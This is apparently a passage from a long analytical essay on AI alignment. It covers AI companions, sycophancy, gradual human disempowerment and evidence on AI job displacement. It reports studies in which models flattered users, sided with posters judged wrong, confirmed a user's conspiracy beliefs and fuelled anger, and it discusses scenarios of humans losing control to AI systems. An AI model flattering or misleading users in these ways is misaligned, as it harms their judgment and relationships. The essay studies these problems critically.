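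These findings would make sense if a companion relieved loneliness on the evening someone used it but, over months, replaced people who might have relieved it better. This is roughly what happens to the user in the companion case. But the long-term studies that suggest this are mostly correlational, and the effects seem to vary a lot from person to person. For example, a widower who cannot leave the house may have few human contacts for a companion to displace.

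### Why people like answers that mislead them

The evidence that people can prefer a worse answer is stronger. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models for *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

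In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic model and others to one that agreed less readily. Afterwards, the sycophantic model's users rated themselves 25% higher than the others did on how right they had been, and 10% lower on their willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also rated the model's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on people's judgments were larger in a separate experiment, in which 804 people read an invented dilemma and a single AI reply to it.

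Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised, and being willing to use a model again is very different from depending on it. The conflicts were also fairly minor. Still, because the researchers assigned the models at random, the difference in people's judgments cannot be due to self-righteous people seeking out flattering models. The harm is also partly an externality, since a friend who never gets an apology did not agree to the conversation that prevented it.

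In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it was too agreeable. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. By OpenAI's account, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

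Sharma and colleagues looked for more serious effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. They defined a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it led a person to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not authentically their own, or to actions against their values. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, since a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does next. Claude rated the conversations so that researchers did not have to read them, and on a test set over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

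Only 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a user's belief that people were conspiring against him. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Problems were more common when the subject was personal. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

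The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average, as did those where users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted and then wished they had not, writing things like "it wasn't me".

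The contrast suggests that ratings can reveal only the harms that users notice. The companion's user has not noticed any, so his high ratings are weak evidence that there are none. They are not evidence of harm either, since people also give high ratings to assistants that have helped them.

Another result from the study suggests that training need not be as damaging as the 98% in the earlier calculation. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and selected the best using a standard preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as Claude's answers overall. Training with such a model may therefore avoid making the problem much worse, but it will not solve it.

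### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, asks Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user" without being paternalistic or dishonest. It says Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to use or rely on it more than is in their genuine interest. Askell and Carlsmith want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

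Anthropic's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and relying on Claude for that is fine. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. In the companion case, an assistant that followed this guidance would listen to the user's worries about his sister and at some point suggest that he ring her. Anthropic acknowledges in the preface that Claude's behaviour may fall short of these aims.

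OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company intends to optimise its models' answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle relationships with teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The commitment on time requires a lot of judgment, because somebody has to decide which of the companion user's evenings did him good, and he would probably say all of them did.

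None of this guidance on wellbeing and reliance would help the clerks, since they are not users of the agent that replaced them. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude's work to be good for society. A clerk might appeal to that aim, but it is much more general than the guidance on reliance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk from AI. Job loss seems a good example, since no change in how a model phrases its answers will restore the 40 lost salaries.

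### Who decides what is good for the user

An assistant that steers people towards a better life needs some idea of what a better life is, and they may not share it. Many people would resent a companion that kept telling them to go out and make friends. *Positive Alignment* acknowledges this danger and distinguishes guidance that a person has consented to from guidance that experts impose. On this view, one user should be able to authorise his companion to remind him about his sister even on evenings when he would rather not hear it, and another should be able to have it follow instructions and otherwise leave his life alone.

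Consent is a good safeguard if the companion asks for it early. After six months, the user's answer will partly reflect how the companion has changed his habits. Kirk and colleagues raise this difficulty about self-determination. A developer could have the companion ask the user on the first evening what he would like his life to be like in a year, and return to his answer later. He should be free to change his mind, but having the earlier answer to compare against would make him more likely to notice that he had.

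The complaint about paternalism also tends to overlook that a companion that invites him to keep talking 98% of the time is already influencing him, although nobody chose that influence for his benefit. Some kinds of influence are still unacceptable. Suggesting that he ring his sister is honest, and he can ignore the suggestion, but pretending to be unavailable so that he would go out would be manipulative, even if he enjoyed the evening.

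A related objection is that people disagree about the good life, so a few companies should not build their own view of it into assistants that a billion people use. *Positive Alignment* agrees, and proposes that many communities and institutions should share the work. Developers would supply adaptable models, and other organisations would use them to build versions with different values. A parent, for example, might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. People who disliked one version could switch to another.

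Letting people choose their assistant would prevent a single company from deciding how everybody should live, but it might bring back the original problem that what people like can differ from what is good for them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the model that flattered them. If people choose assistants in the same way, a competitive market will supply a lot of flattery.

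Developers can make some improvements without a complete theory of wellbeing. A man who comes to believe falsely that his family is spying on him, and breaks off contact with them, is likely to be worse off on any of the four theories, because he is frightened, his desires rest on a falsehood, he has lost people who loved him and his judgment has deteriorated. A developer can therefore train an assistant not to confirm such beliefs, even if the theories may disagree about other cases, such as whether a contented recluse is living well.

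Measurement is currently the weakest part of the programme. *Positive Alignment* reports that current tests of flourishing mostly use single questions and answers, which cannot detect a dependence that develops over months. It calls for long studies of people's mood, loneliness, skills and autonomy. It also suggests quicker measures, such as whether people can later do alone what the assistant helped them do. But a developer who trained a model on any one of these measures could repeat the mistake made with ratings. For instance, a companion rewarded for reducing loneliness each evening might do so by keeping the user at home.

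Developers can measure particular kinds of bad behaviour without an agreed measure of a good life. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested two OpenAI models in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o and did less to reinforce delusions, so a developer's choices can make a difference. In the same audit, models behaved quite differently in the chat interface than through the programming interface that researchers normally use. Automated tests may therefore miss what users experience.

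### What a narrow definition already covers

Many of these failures would count as misalignment even if alignment did not include wellbeing. OpenAI did not want its updated model to fuel people's anger, so the model failed its developer as well as its users. The people who regretted sending Claude's messages did not, on reflection, want to send them. And people who ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel presumably want to know, at least some of the time. A model that tries to please them instead of telling them is not intent-aligned, unless it has honestly mistaken what they want.

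Askell and Carlsmith's proposed test for reliance fits the narrow definition too, since Christiano also had in mind an idealised version of what a person wants. A developer who rejected positive alignment as too ambitious could use the same test and build much the same AI companion.

The definitions of alignment differ more if the AI companion is aligned with a company that wants long conversations. Someone who cares about the user then needs a further reason to object. That reason could be the user's wellbeing, or the simpler principle that an assistant should be loyal to the person it is talking to, which does not depend on a theory of the good life.

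The other difficult case is a user who has thought it over. Suppose he has read the studies, considered how little he sees of his sister, and decided he still prefers the companion. An assistant that tries to do what he wants will keep him company. If friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, he is making a mistake, and his life is going less well than it could. But *Positive Alignment* would leave the choice to him, so a positively aligned companion would also keep him company.

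## The view that human work keeps institutions responsive to people

Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could end up with less say in how their society is run without any AI system disobeying anyone. This could happen even if AI companions respect their users' considered wishes and firms compensate every clerk they replace. People would hand over one task after another, usually for a sensible reason, until they could no longer influence what happens to them, whereas in the more familiar scenario a powerful system suddenly seizes control.

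### Why firms and states have served people

People control institutions deliberately when they vote, sue, protest or take their business elsewhere. But firms and states have also had to treat people tolerably because they could not function without them. A firm needs staff who turn up and customers who can pay. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and it needs most other people to cooperate without being forced. Nobody had to design this dependence, and it restrains even rulers who care nothing for their subjects, because a government that left its people hungry and unschooled would generally become poorer and weaker than its neighbours.

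AI could remove institutions' need for human workers. If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply than people, a firm that goes on employing people will lose business to one that doesn't. People could therefore lose influence even if firms only want cheaper work. The same applies to public offices and armies. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd, and a government whose machines always followed orders would not face that risk.

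People's deliberate control over institutions weakens as well. Consumers influence what firms produce only as far as they have money to spend, and most people get their money from wages. People would still have their votes, but politicians might come to rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and even explain existing law. Voters would also get much of their information from AI. Officials might begin to regard human decisions as slow and insecure, often correctly.

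Culture changes in a similar way. In the past, an idea that left its believers poor or dead tended not to last. Once AI systems do the work and write most of the articles, songs and arguments, such an idea could spread without harming the economy.

Kulveit and colleagues think that losses in each area speed up losses in the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing people can lobby for rules that let them replace more. A government that depends on those companies for revenue will hesitate to restrain them, and voters who have grown up with AI in charge of most things may not see why the government should step in. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for doing so.

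People might lose influence even before they lose their jobs. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose newspapers that let an AI system choose what to cover publish twice as many stories as newspapers that don't, and so drive them out of business. If the AI's choices differ consistently from those journalists would have made, the news will reflect human judgement less, even though every surviving newspaper still employs journalists.

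### A state that stops taxing wages

A hypothetical country has 10 million workers, each earning $50,000 a year and paying 30% of it in tax. The state also collects $50 billion from profits. AI then takes over so much of the work that total wages fall by four-fifths, far more than anything seen in today's employment figures. Taxable profits rise to $1 trillion, and the state takes 30% of those too.

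| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | $500bn | $100bn |
| Tax on wages | $150bn | $30bn |
| Tax on profits | $50bn | $300bn |
| Total revenue | $200bn | $330bn |
| Wage tax lost if a tenth of workers strike for a year | $15bn (7.5% of revenue) | $3bn (0.9%) |
| Tax an average worker pays in 40 years | $600,000 | $120,000 |

The state is much richer than before, but it has less reason to listen to its workers. A strike that would once have caused a budget crisis now costs less than 1% of revenue. If ten companies earn equal shares of all the profits, losing one would cost the state $30 billion, or 9% of revenue, so a finance minister would have good reason to put the companies' concerns first. The state also has less reason to educate anyone. If schooling a child costs $150,000, the state used to get back four times that amount and would now lose money.

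The government could still afford to look after everybody. A 45% tax on profits would pay for all its old services and leave $280 billion, or $28,000 for each worker, which is exactly the average take-home pay that workers lost. The worry is that the government would no longer need to look after people, and that they would have little power to make it do so.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect powerful states and companies to lose their incentive to care about ordinary people once AI makes those people unnecessary to the economy. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of states that get their income from oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine also expect social mobility to stop, since AI would eventually outdo even exceptionally talented people.

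The example shows a tendency, since governments do not always follow their financial interests. Most democracies treat pensioners rather well, even though pensioners no longer work. They vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to become pensioners themselves. This is good evidence that a group can keep its influence without working, but weaker evidence that nearly everyone could, because today's pensioners live among workers who pay for their pensions and whose cooperation the state still needs.

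### Job loss as an extreme risk

At a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Altman had called superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that he might have meant its effect on jobs. Many people on Twitter mocked the remark, but Jess Whittlestone, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, thinks job loss may itself threaten human survival. If AI replaced nearly all human work, people might have too little power to secure the resources they need to survive. An economy that mostly served AI systems might even stop maintaining the farms and supply chains that keep people alive.

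Whittlestone identifies three assumptions behind this argument. AI would have to become better than people at most cognitive tasks, employers would have to automate a large majority of economically valuable work, and people would have to fail to keep high-level control of the AI systems doing that work. She considers these assumptions debatable but reasonable. The argument depends most on the third assumption, which most of its critics attack.

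Her policy conclusions differ from the usual ones. A basic income would give people money to live on, but not power in a society that had no use for their labour. She suggests asking whether people should keep some jobs, perhaps in politics or infrastructure, because of the power that goes with them. Protecting only those jobs would be strange if the sole concern were unemployed people's incomes. She also praises the suggestion in *Gradual Disempowerment* that researchers track AI's share of the economy, so that people can see the problem coming.

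The argument gives people who care only about catastrophe a reason to care about the displacement of workers. Christiano left such problems out of alignment partly because he thought they were less urgent. That reason doesn't apply to mass displacement if it could permanently end human control over the future, since that is the same loss that makes misalignment urgent. His other reason, that different problems need different techniques, still applies.

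Replacing the 40 clerks was not a catastrophe by this argument, because they found other work, still pay taxes, and have new employers who would notice if they walked out. It would take 200,000 such firms to displace 8 million people, and even then the argument would apply only if those people could not find new jobs that mattered to somebody. But no single firm would make a noticeable difference to the total, so none would have a reason to stop. In this respect mass displacement resembles air pollution more than a faulty product, and inspecting any one agent would reveal nothing wrong.

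### The mortality argument

An essay posted on two forums for people concerned about AI risk argues on different grounds that falling labour participation belongs among the main alignment risks. Its author estimates a 30% to 50% chance that AI will cause sustained unemployment of about 20% or more within twenty years, and argues that unemployment that high would kill people through stress, addiction, suicide and heart disease. The author compares a 50% chance of 50 million deaths with a 0.5% chance of 5 billion. Each comes to 25 million expected deaths, so on these figures the two risks deserve about equal attention.

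The death figures come mainly from Harvey Brenner, who studied unemployment and health for the US Congress in the 1970s. The essay reports that each extra percentage point of unemployment raises American mortality by about 2%, or 37,000 to 48,000 deaths, and at one point describes these as yearly deaths over the following two to five years. Brenner's 1976 study associated about 37,000 deaths with a one-point rise sustained for six years, and that number seems to be the total for all six years. If so, the yearly number would be closer to 6,000.

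The essay's larger totals exceed even what its own rate implies. It suggests that unemployment above 20% for more than a year would probably cause more than a million American deaths annually. At 48,000 deaths per percentage point, a rise from zero to 20% unemployment gives 960,000. A total above a million requires assuming that the effect grows as unemployment continues or as the population increases. The figure of 100 million deaths worldwide extends the calculation to unemployment levels and countries that Brenner did not study.

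The essay also overstates the evidence by calling it highly conclusive. In *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (2000), the economist Christopher Ruhm compared American states between 1972 and 1991 and found that a one-point rise in unemployment went with about 0.5% fewer deaths. Unemployment could still be bad for the unemployed, because total deaths also reflect the majority who keep their jobs in a recession and may drive less or breathe cleaner air. But Ruhm's result means that multiplying Brenner's rate by a forecast of unemployment doesn't give a reliable number of deaths. Neither Brenner's findings nor Ruhm's are much of a guide to a country where a quarter of the workforce has been idle for a decade.

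The essay has a better argument that does not depend on these numbers. If AI became dangerous during a depression, governments would have less money and public trust to respond with, and might also face riots. They might already have cut funding for alignment research. This makes unemployment a cause of other AI risks, and it could matter at levels well below those at which people lose all their influence.

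### Full-stack alignment

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) also worry that obedient AI systems can serve institutions that do not serve people. They therefore propose simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value.

The paper's main illustration is a social network. A user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommendation system can observe only how much he clicks and scrolls, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each level does well by its own measure, but the investors' measure reflects hardly anything of what the user wanted. Making the recommendation system more obedient would only make it pursue the company's measure more effectively. The companion case has the same structure if the company wants long conversations.

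Edelman and colleagues give two more reasons such failures persist. Goals that people share can drop out of public discussion because nobody measures them. Once politicians judge schools by test scores, for instance, parents and voters argue about how to raise the scores, and the aim of educating creative or well-rounded citizens goes unstated. Corrections are also slow, because laws take years to change and technology keeps changing in the meantime.

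They blame these failures partly on how people represent values to machines. Most methods use preferences, which record that someone chose A over B but not why. The companion's user may enjoy his evening chats or may be putting off a call to his sister, and his preferences don't show which. Economists have tried to correct for this by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction, but they then need a standard other than preferences to decide which conditions to exclude.

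The other common method is to write values down in ordinary language, as AI companies do. A model told to "be helpful" might give a student the answers to a take-home exam because that helps her pass, or refuse because that helps her learn. The instruction does not settle which kind of help matters more, so the model has to work it out each time.

Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*. A thick model constrains what counts as a value and represents how values fit together, but leaves people free to choose their values. They compare it to a grammar, which rules out some strings of words but doesn't determine what people say. A thick model might exclude aims, such as acquiring wealth, that are only means to something else. It might require that a norm play a real part in some community's life, or that a new value improve on an old one by accounting for something the old one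 missed.

One existing method, *moral graph elicitation*, ranks values using interviews about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants say what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some who at first wanted to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion later mentioned whether she could talk to trusted people with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such consideration to another, and these judgments determine the ranking. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

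That is an impressive level of agreement on such a subject. But the constraints on what counts as a value are less neutral than those of a grammar. A person who sincerely believes that the Bible settles the question could complain that the interview had replaced his value with a milder one.

For the economy, Edelman and colleagues suggest AI-run *market intermediaries* that would bargain for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers by results. A gym might earn money when its members stayed healthy, not just when they renewed their memberships. In the companion case, an intermediary could pay the company less if its users lost touch with their friends. They also suggest taxing activity that does people no good, such as zero-sum financial speculation, more heavily than activity that benefits them.

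The paper says much less about work. It acknowledges that companies' and countries' need for people has restrained harmful economic activity, and it lists the loss of human agency as labour loses value among the failures to prevent. It also criticises markets for failing to account for what people find meaningful to produce as well as to consume. But its remedies mostly treat people as customers, and how to measure the benefit of meaningful work remains an open research question. An intermediary cannot do much for a clerk who has no wages for it to spend. One that bargained for warehouse workers over pace and shifts would resemble a trade union. A union's power has always rested on its members' threat to stop working, which has little force against a firm that can do without them.

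Thick models might help a government understand what people care about if it already wanted to serve them, but they would not give it that motive. Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

### Whether people would keep their property and votes

The most detailed published criticism of gradual disempowerment is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by Tom Davidson from 2025. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that they will still own capital. If AI systems are not paid, all income goes to the human owners. If they are paid, competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, because more of them are easy to make. If that fails, people can tax AI income at more than 50% and keep the proceeds.

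Davidson also addresses the worry that a state might lose interest in paying. The state could use AI taxes to give every citizen some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income, which would not depend on politicians' generosity each year. In the invented country, a fund that paid each worker $28,000 a year at a 5% return would need $560,000 per worker, or $5.6 trillion in total. If the state put the entire $130 billion increase in revenue into the fund each year, reaching that total would take 43 years without investment growth, or about 24 years with returns reinvested. The state would have to keep paying in throughout that period, while its reasons for doing so grew weaker.

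One *Gradual Disempowerment* author points out in reply that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson answers that this is already true. But a worker who loses his savings today can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing. If everybody lived on investments, they would all be in the pensioner's position, and a government that confiscated their shares would do them much more harm.

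Davidson's main conclusion is that power would probably end up with a few people. The owners of AI companies and the leaders of the United States and China would not need anyone else's labour, but he can't see how they would lose control themselves if their systems were aligned. He guesses that the disempowerment of *all* humans despite technical alignment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

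This objection seems right, but it leaves the connection between work and influence largely intact. Only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on, and the rest would have lost their influence whether a few billionaires remained in charge or nobody did. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because a society that fears a small elite will want to spread the ownership of AI, while one that fears competition among everybody will want agreements to slow down.

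*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues instead that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so protection against most kinds of disempowerment will have to be political. Voters can have a say in where the returns from automation go.

Defenders of the original argument reply that formal power can outlast real power. Medieval English kings had a good deal of say over what the customs service collected and how to spend it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the present king has practically no say over either. Voters might similarly keep electing governments that do whatever their AI systems determine is necessary.

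A reader of the exchange objected that English kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. So the example shows that an office can outlast its power, but not that people lose power without noticing. Voters who noticed would presumably resist, and could do so most effectively while the economy still needed them.

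This last point also bears on Davidson's suggestion that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. He argues that it would unfold slowly, so people will understand it better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them respond. That is a good reason not to settle every detail of policy now, but a weaker reason to delay measures that depend on workers' bargaining power. A general strike that could put serious pressure on the invented state before the transition would have little effect afterwards.

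### Whether aligned AI could represent people

If AI systems are aligned, people can ask them for advice. Davidson finds it hard to believe that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would keep competing until they became irrelevant while truthful assistants warned them about it. They could agree to stop, and the agreement would need few parties. Ordinary people could also have AI representatives to follow politics for them, negotiate on their behalf and invest their savings.

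Critics of this idea begin with competition. Suppose two rival companies each ask their AI systems to make them as strong as possible, but one adds that people must stay in charge. The other will probably win, since it can act without waiting for people to meet. Its directors might then hold power only in name. They may have given up control, which would otherwise have been foolish, because they believed their rival was about to do the same. How often this happens depends on how much human oversight slows a company down and whether governments can require it of every company, neither of which is known.

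*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, by one of the original paper's authors, raises a different problem, which is that firms and states would have representatives too and could spend far more on them. A person who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and a clever plaintiff sometimes outwits them. A plaintiff with a cheap AI model would have less hope against a company that could run the best model available for as long as it liked. The company's systems could also share information and follow one plan, while millions of personal representatives pursued different aims.

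The essay still recommends building such representatives, because people would be worse off if only companies and governments had them. But it concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. One reader proposed that the government assign every citizen an equally powerful representative, which would debate the others under fixed rules in a sort of enormous parliament. This would address the difference in spending, but citizens would then depend on the state, whose reasons for serving them were already in doubt.

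In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) proposes a less ambitious measure. Governments would require AI developers to let other companies adapt and align their models, though the developers would not have to release the models publicly. People could then get an AI representative from a company they trusted, even if that company had not built the underlying model. Greenblatt doubts that huge numbers of people would die because their labour lost its value, but he still thinks some targeted measures are worthwhile.

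Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people in power. One of the original paper's authors replies that gradual disempowerment doesn't require misalignment if "aligned" means roughly intent-aligned, but does if it means doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The two could therefore describe the same future and disagree about whether its AI was aligned.

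### Oil, aristocrats and earlier machines

Earlier automation did not end popular influence. In Britain, for example, the vote spread during the century when machines transformed industry. Machines took over particular tasks and made people more productive at others, so employers and armies still needed them. One of Whittlestone's readers expects this to continue. People could not read 10,000 years ago or program 500 years ago, and those working with AI may find things to do that nobody can now imagine.

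New tasks may appear, but they help workers keep their influence only if people do them better or more cheaply than AI does. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take up the new tasks as well, which no earlier machine could. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people were still better at some valuable kinds of work, new tasks might well go to people again, as they did in the past. Relying on that would be rash, given how quickly AI has improved so far.

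Norway is a more encouraging case than the industrial revolution. It has earned an enormous income from oil since the 1970s and has remained a democracy that looks after its citizens, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. A country that set up a citizens' fund before AI displaced many workers might do equally well. However, oil did not replace Norway's workers. Most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so their case does not show how a government would treat citizens it did not need.

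A few people deny that losing power would be so bad. In a comment on the announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett suggested that gradual and peaceful human disempowerment could be a good thing from an impartial point of view. He observed that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution and that hardly anyone now regrets it. One of the paper's authors has used the same example to warn that owning today's capital may not protect people for long. The aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections, but a vast new source of wealth still grew up mostly outside their control.

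Aristocrats who lost their power, however, could still find work in the society that replaced theirs. An earl's grandson who inherited nothing could become a banker or a schoolteacher. If AI did those jobs better, people who had lost their power could not work their way back into the economy, and how well they lived would depend on what the AI systems, or their owners, chose to give them.

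## What people lose when AI takes their work

A government could send money to people without work, but whether that would be enough depends on what a job gives people besides pay. If it gives them nothing else, taxes and transfers could deal with displacement, and someone with a narrow definition of alignment could reasonably leave the problem to economic policy. But if a job also gives people things they value and cannot buy, even generous payments would leave them worse off, and it matters more whether AI has to take the job at all.

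Policy advisers already disagree about whether to prioritize cash payments or jobs. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper on how governments should respond if AI can do most human work, centers its plan on a negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings fall below a certain level. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, puts full employment ahead of cash payments. He would use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

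### How many jobs have gone

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if the number had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. This shortfall is the main finding of *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off, but this is still displacement if AI is the reason.

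It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall AI caused. The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual employment and its earlier trend, so it includes the effects of anything else that slowed hiring. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic. Levanon argues in *Three Million Missing Jobs* that the right comparison is with an economy in which generative AI never arrived. Nobody can observe that economy, and small changes in assumptions about it change the estimate a lot. If white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, no jobs are missing.

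The report also compares industries, which is more informative. In the year to June 2026, the share of job postings open to beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. A general slump would not produce that pattern, though higher interest rates might if they hurt those industries more than others.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore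 about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so 19% is not the share of exposed jobs that young workers lost.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across the whole sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread displacement. As in the Burning Glass report, firms have mostly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more of them.

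Brynjolfsson and colleagues test rival explanations one at a time. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for each occupation's exposure to interest rates. It has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Young workers have lost ground mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, not in those where people use it for help with tasks. We would not expect that pattern if interest rates were the cause.

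Other results weaken the case that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, which may be because demand for graduates fell for some other reason or because AI is better at the kind of knowledge graduates learn from books. Exposed and less exposed jobs had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

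Axios (2026) reported in June on two other papers that attribute young people's difficulties to remote work. That would make sense if firms are reluctant to hire beginners when nobody is in the office to train them. The gap in the payroll data persists after adjusting for remote work, so remote work is probably not the whole explanation. But remote work and AI reached many of the same office jobs within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

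*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest, with the lowest-paid workers hit hardest. It found no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok estimate the wage loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. They used records of what people ask Claude to do to identify the most exposed of 321 occupations, then compared changes in pay and employment between those occupations and the rest after ChatGPT's release. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced all occupations alike, but anything else that affected the exposed occupations differently would be counted as an effect of AI.

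Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the opposite, that firms had changed the number of jobs but not base pay. The findings on jobs may differ because of age, since a fall in employment among 22-year-olds can disappear in the total for an occupation. The difference in the findings on pay is harder to explain. By mid-2026, some young Americans had probably lost a first office job to AI, but the evidence for any larger effect was weak. That isn't very reassuring, because firms take time to reorganise around a new technology and the AI they can now buy is much better than what they had in 2024.

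These findings make the case of the 40 clerks seem unusual. A more typical firm would keep its clerks and not replace them when they left. It could not compensate the young woman who would have been hired next, because nobody, including her, knows that she missed out on the job. A state benefit could reach her, but only if it also went to many people who would never have been clerks.

### What people say they would give up

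Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he works. Among the workers, 26% valued their jobs mainly for the pay and benefits. A third were motivated by the work itself, because it gave them a sense of purpose, taught them something or contributed to society. Another 23% cared most about the company of other people, and 17% about recognition and prestige. These proportions were much the same at every level of income and in manual and office jobs, which shows that finding meaning in work is not limited to professionals.

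Jacobs also asked what guaranteed income would persuade people to leave their jobs. The offers ranged from 60% to 120% of their current salary, and people would keep their health care, pension and paid leave. According to *What is Work For?*, a slight majority would have left for 80% or less, and about 65% for 90% or less. But a fifth would have stayed even at 120%. The share who would have stayed was 21% among people on low incomes, 18% among those on middle incomes and 22% among those on high incomes.

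Someone who refuses a guaranteed 120% of his salary to stop working would be richer without the job, so something other than pay keeps him there, unless he distrusts the guarantee. A transfer that merely replaced his wages would leave him worse off by his own account. Most people would accept less than their salary to stop, but they may still value more than the money. A person who accepts 80% gives up some pay and everything else the job provides because she thinks the free hours, perhaps forty a week, are worth more. As Jacobs points out, she may also intend to use them for something meaningful and unpaid.

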